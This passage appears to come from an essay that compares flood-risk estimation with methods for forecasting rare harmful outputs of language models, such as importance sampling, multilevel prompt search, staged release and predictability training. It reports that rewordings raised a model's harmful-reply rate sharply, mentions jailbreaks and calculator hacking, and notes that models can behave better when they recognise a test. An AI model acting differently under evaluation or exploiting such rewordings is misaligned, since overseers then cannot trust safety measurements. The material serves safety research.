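For language models, the counterpart is the record of failures in earlier deployments. In mid-2025, ChatGPT was handling messages at a rate of about 900 billion a year. If one in 1,000 occurrences of a failure would become known, and none did in a year at that rate, the rule of three puts the failure's rate below about 3 per billion messages. A test of a million conversations with no failures gives a bound 900 times higher.

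That calculation depends on knowing how likely a failure is to become known. A chatbot's offensive public posts attract attention within hours, but a user who obtains weapon instructions has good reason to keep them secret. The bound also describes old models, which may have failed less often than the new one.

Incident records are more useful as a list of inputs to test. A developer can run the prompt behind an old failure on a new model thousands of times, whereas a hydrologist can't repeat the Ahr's 1804 flood. But developers often train new models on known failures, so the absence of failures on those prompts is only weak evidence that a model will handle similar ones.

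### Simulating the process

For more than 75 years, US engineers have designed high-hazard dams and nuclear plants using "probable maximum precipitation", the greatest rainfall supposedly possible at a site. They estimate it by imagining that record storms had struck the site and increasing the rain to reflect the moistest air that could occur there. Some of the records are crude. For example, the 1935 figure of 560 mm in under three hours in Texas came from a cattle trough.

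*Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (National Academies, 2024) found no compelling case that rainfall has an upper limit, and noted that storms have exceeded some estimates of that limit. It recommended designing for a depth of rain that has an extremely low chance of being exceeded each year, and estimating that depth from very large sets of simulated weather. The chance must be lower when more structures are at risk. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, so a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 for each would mean roughly two catastrophic failures a year.

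In *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, Paciorek and Cooley (2025) tried this with 10,560 years of weather from a fast machine-learning simulator. They fitted a tail to the 499 wettest days at each location. Their estimates of 1,000-year and 10,000-year rainfall closely matched the values read directly from the simulated record. Curves fitted to yearly maxima gave estimates that were much too high, especially in the wettest places. With so much data, they could also set the cutoff high enough that analyzing each season separately made little difference.

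The standard error was generally under 15%, except for some million-year estimates. That figure includes only sampling error within the simulation. The simulator produced rainfall more extreme than any in its training data, but Paciorek and Cooley did not establish that real storms would behave the same way. They say checking this is difficult or impossible for the most extreme events. The National Academies committee wanted a dedicated project to evaluate the simulators before engineers rely on them.

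Developers of language models can do something similar by replaying real conversations or having another model play the users. They have an advantage over hydrologists because they can test the real model and have to simulate only its users and tools. Even so, faults in the test environment caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's deployment simulation.

Replayed conversations are realistic but limited to past requests. Synthetic users can produce any number of new requests and react to the model's replies, but a language model trained to imitate users will probably write too few of the strangest requests. A developer can check for this by building the synthetic users from one month's traffic, then comparing the highest risk scores among their requests with the highest among real requests from the next month. This check can't validate the simulation for requests rarer than those in the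 real sample.

### Measuring rare replies

A simulation still wastes most of its replies if failures are rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the waste with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes reply x, and q(x) the probability that the altered copy does. Let h(x) be 1 if a judge model labels the reply harmful and 0 if not. The estimate from k replies is the average of

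h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

Suppose half of the copy's replies are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful reply then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the original model's estimated failure rate is 1 in 10,000 replies. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would have less than a 5% chance of including a failure.

The estimate is right on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful reply that the original can. A single estimate may still be far too low if the original sometimes fails in a way that the copy almost never does. Angell and colleagues checked their method against 10,000 ordinary replies to each request, so the check provides little evidence about rates much below 1 in 10,000.

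A newer method, from Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trains the altered copy and needs no examples of the failure. They tested it on more than 300 events whose probabilities they had estimated independently, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, estimates from 128 replies were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value in 95% of runs. The test events, such as the appearance of a particular token, were much simpler than real harm, and the largest model had 2.6 billion parameters. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and concentrate the sampling on partly written replies that seem to be heading toward a failure.

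All these methods estimate the risk of one given input, and a small change to that input can change the risk enormously. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to create jailbreaks. The estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful reply to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest rewording. Choosing the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect, but users as a group also try many wordings.

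To forecast the risk of new queries, a developer therefore needs estimates for many inputs. If F(τ) is the fraction of queries whose p is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests and used it to predict the worst of the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both sets.

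The method would be more useful on a random sample of real traffic. A developer could estimate p for each query and then fit the tail. This would use a measure of actual harmful replies instead of the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues used. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers usually couldn't do it.

### Climbing the tail in steps

Eshra and colleagues need only to send prompts and read the replies. They divide a rare event into a series of more common ones. They start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the highest scores. Small changes to those prompts produce a new set of 1,000 that all score at least as high as the 100th, and the process repeats. If Fⱼ is the event of passing the j-th threshold, then

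P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ given F₁) · … · P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁)

Each full step multiplies the probability by 0.1, so three steps reach the 1-in-1,000 level. In one run, the score was the length of Claude Sonnet 4.6's reply, and the target event was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens.

| Fraction of prompts | Length reached or exceeded (tokens) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 878 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,719 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,118 |
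| 1 in 3,000 | 20,000 |

The run took 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one reply that long. Extrapolating from the table's first two rows with a straight line on logarithmic axes gives about 4,600 tokens for the 1-in-3,000 prompt, less than a quarter of the measured value. The thresholds are noisy because they come from a single run, but the longest replies may also be a separate kind of event, in which the model gets stuck and can't finish.

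These prompts look nothing like ordinary requests. Eshra and colleagues generate random points and convert them to text using a small language model's representation of tokens. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Sonnet. Using a different small language model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, and they describe the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". Like every estimate of a rare failure, their estimates hold only for the chosen distribution of inputs.

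The method also needs a score that rises gradually on the way to a failure. If one jailbreak works but no similar prompt does, the method's steps may not lead to it. Yang and colleagues report a similar weakness in the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which also searches by making small changes, in this case to replies. That method found no examples of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

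### Safety margins

Flood agencies seldom model changing risk directly. *Recommendations for future research and practice on non-stationarity in UK flooding* (Luxford and Faulkner, 2020) reviewed practice in six other countries and found that only Switzerland applied time-varying models to river floods. Elsewhere, engineers usually assume that flood risk is constant, then add a safety factor or an extra check. Canadian guidance suggests that multiplying the estimate by "a reasonable but conservative factor" may be more cost-effective than using a complicated model. Several German states add a climate factor when they design flood defences, and North Rhine-Westphalia checks its designs against additional scenarios.

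A safety margin works when the size of the error is roughly known. In the worked forecast, a developer could allow for sampling error by planning for a p of 0.30, the top of the 95% interval, instead of 0.017. Past errors can also suggest a margin. A factor of five would have covered most of OpenAI's forecasts from deployment simulation, but not the one for calculator hacking. In the earlier example of a jailbreak missing from the test, the forecast was too low by a factor of 24,000, and a margin that large would rule out releasing almost any model.

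Engineers can add a safety margin by building a levee higher, which keeps out larger floods whatever their cause. A developer has to add one by setting a stricter limit for release, serving fewer users or adding another safeguard. A filter that stops 90% of harmful replies cuts the failure rate tenfold on average, but it may do nothing against a jailbreak that works on both the model and the filter. Margins therefore help with sampling error and modest changes in traffic, but they are a poor defense against unknown kinds of input.

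### Regular new forecasts and staged release

A US law, *Improving probable maximum precipitation estimates*, calls for a plan to update those estimates within six years of the National Academies report and at least every ten years after that. Each update must consider changing conditions. Updating estimates regularly suits AI systems better than rivers, because although a language model needs a new forecast every time it changes, rerunning a test takes only hours or days.

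Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with a small share of users. If the first N replies contain no failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3/N. A second stage ten times as large would then produce at most 30 failures on average, whatever the value of N.

That may be acceptable for failures that do limited harm, since the developer can withdraw the model when the first ones appear, but it is far too many if a single failure would be a catastrophe. A developer relying on pass-or-fail results alone could keep the expected number below 0.03 only by making the next stage one-hundredth the size of the last, so the release could never expand.

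Risk scores make better use of each stage. If the developer forecasts the next, ten-times-larger stage by fitting the 100 highest scores from the current one, the standard error is only about 0.7σ. The forecast still assumes that early users resemble later ones, but employees and volunteers may not, and attackers may show little interest until a model is widely available.

### Training a model to have a predictable tail

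Engineers can change a river, but a dam often makes its extreme floods harder to extrapolate. The reservoir absorbs moderate floods and, once full, lets the largest ones through. Schwarzer and Niekum do the reverse with a model, fine-tuning it so that its worst scores follow the pattern of the milder ones. The training repeats four steps:

1. Split a large set of inputs at random into a small fit set and a large deployment set.
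2. Fit a line to the highest scores in the fit set and extend it.
3. Compare the line with the highest scores in the deployment set.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the squared differences.

A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run of the password game that used the same split throughout and had no protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. In their main method, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore discard the part of each adjustment that would raise a risk score. They also penalize changes to the model's ordinary behavior.

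They compared this with training the model directly to lower its risk scores and with the simple forecast correction described earlier. The table shows the factor by which squared forecast error fell on new sets.

| Method | Password game | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Correction only | Under 6 | 6 |
| Training to lower risk | Under 6 | 15 |
| Training to lower risk, plus correction | Under 6 | 26 |
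| Training for predictability | 60 | 14 |
| Training for predictability, plus correction | 75 | 52 |

In the password game, a 60-fold cut takes a typical error from a factor of about 60 to about 1.7. Ordinary training and training for predictability both lowered the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so lower risk alone doesn't explain the better forecast. In the grid, training for predictability did better than ordinary training only with the correction.

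This is early evidence. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested only the kinds of input they had trained on. The training also needs scores at deployment scale, including for the rare kinds, so it can't prepare a model for a jailbreak nobody has thought of. On real toxic prompts, their first attempts ruined the model's replies. The gentler version described earlier left them normal but improved the forecast far less than the main method did in the password game.

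Training could have made the password game's score misleading by teaching the model to leak the password after the first token. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies, and in 170 of those it did so only after the first token. Neither trained version leaked it at all. The result is reassuring, but real harm has no definition that exact, and a developer would need several measures of harm that were not used in training.

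### How models differ from rivers

Several of these remedies depend on rerunning or copying the model, which hydrologists cannot do with a river. Forecasts of AI failures can also be checked much sooner than forecasts of floods. At 2.5 billion replies a day, a failure with a return period of a billion replies should occur about 17 times in a week, whereas checking an estimate of the 10,000-year flood on a single river would take far longer than a lifetime. The obstacles to checking AI forecasts are detecting the failures and persuading companies to publish the results.

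The drawback of exact copying is that a weakness in one copy is in all of them, so a prompt that exploits it once can work for millions of users on the same day. By contrast, a flood on the Ahr doesn't make the American River rise. Attackers also adapt, so even a perfect record of past traffic may not describe the next attack.

A river's flood record usually remains partly relevant for decades, even if the river changes. Developers replace AI models within months, often before anyone has compared the forecast of a model's failures with what happened. The evidence that carries over to the next model is mainly about the forecasting method, such as how often its forecasts were too low and by how much.

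Measuring a river also doesn't change how high it rises, whereas a model can behave better when it recognizes a test, and none of the remedies that rely on testing corrects for this. Importance sampling uses responses from an altered copy of the model and corrects for the alteration, so it estimates how the original model would respond to the test prompt, including any extra caution from recognizing the test. Pooling several models that all recognize the test narrows the uncertainty interval without correcting the estimate. Monitoring real traffic avoids the problem, but it detects failures only after they have reached users.
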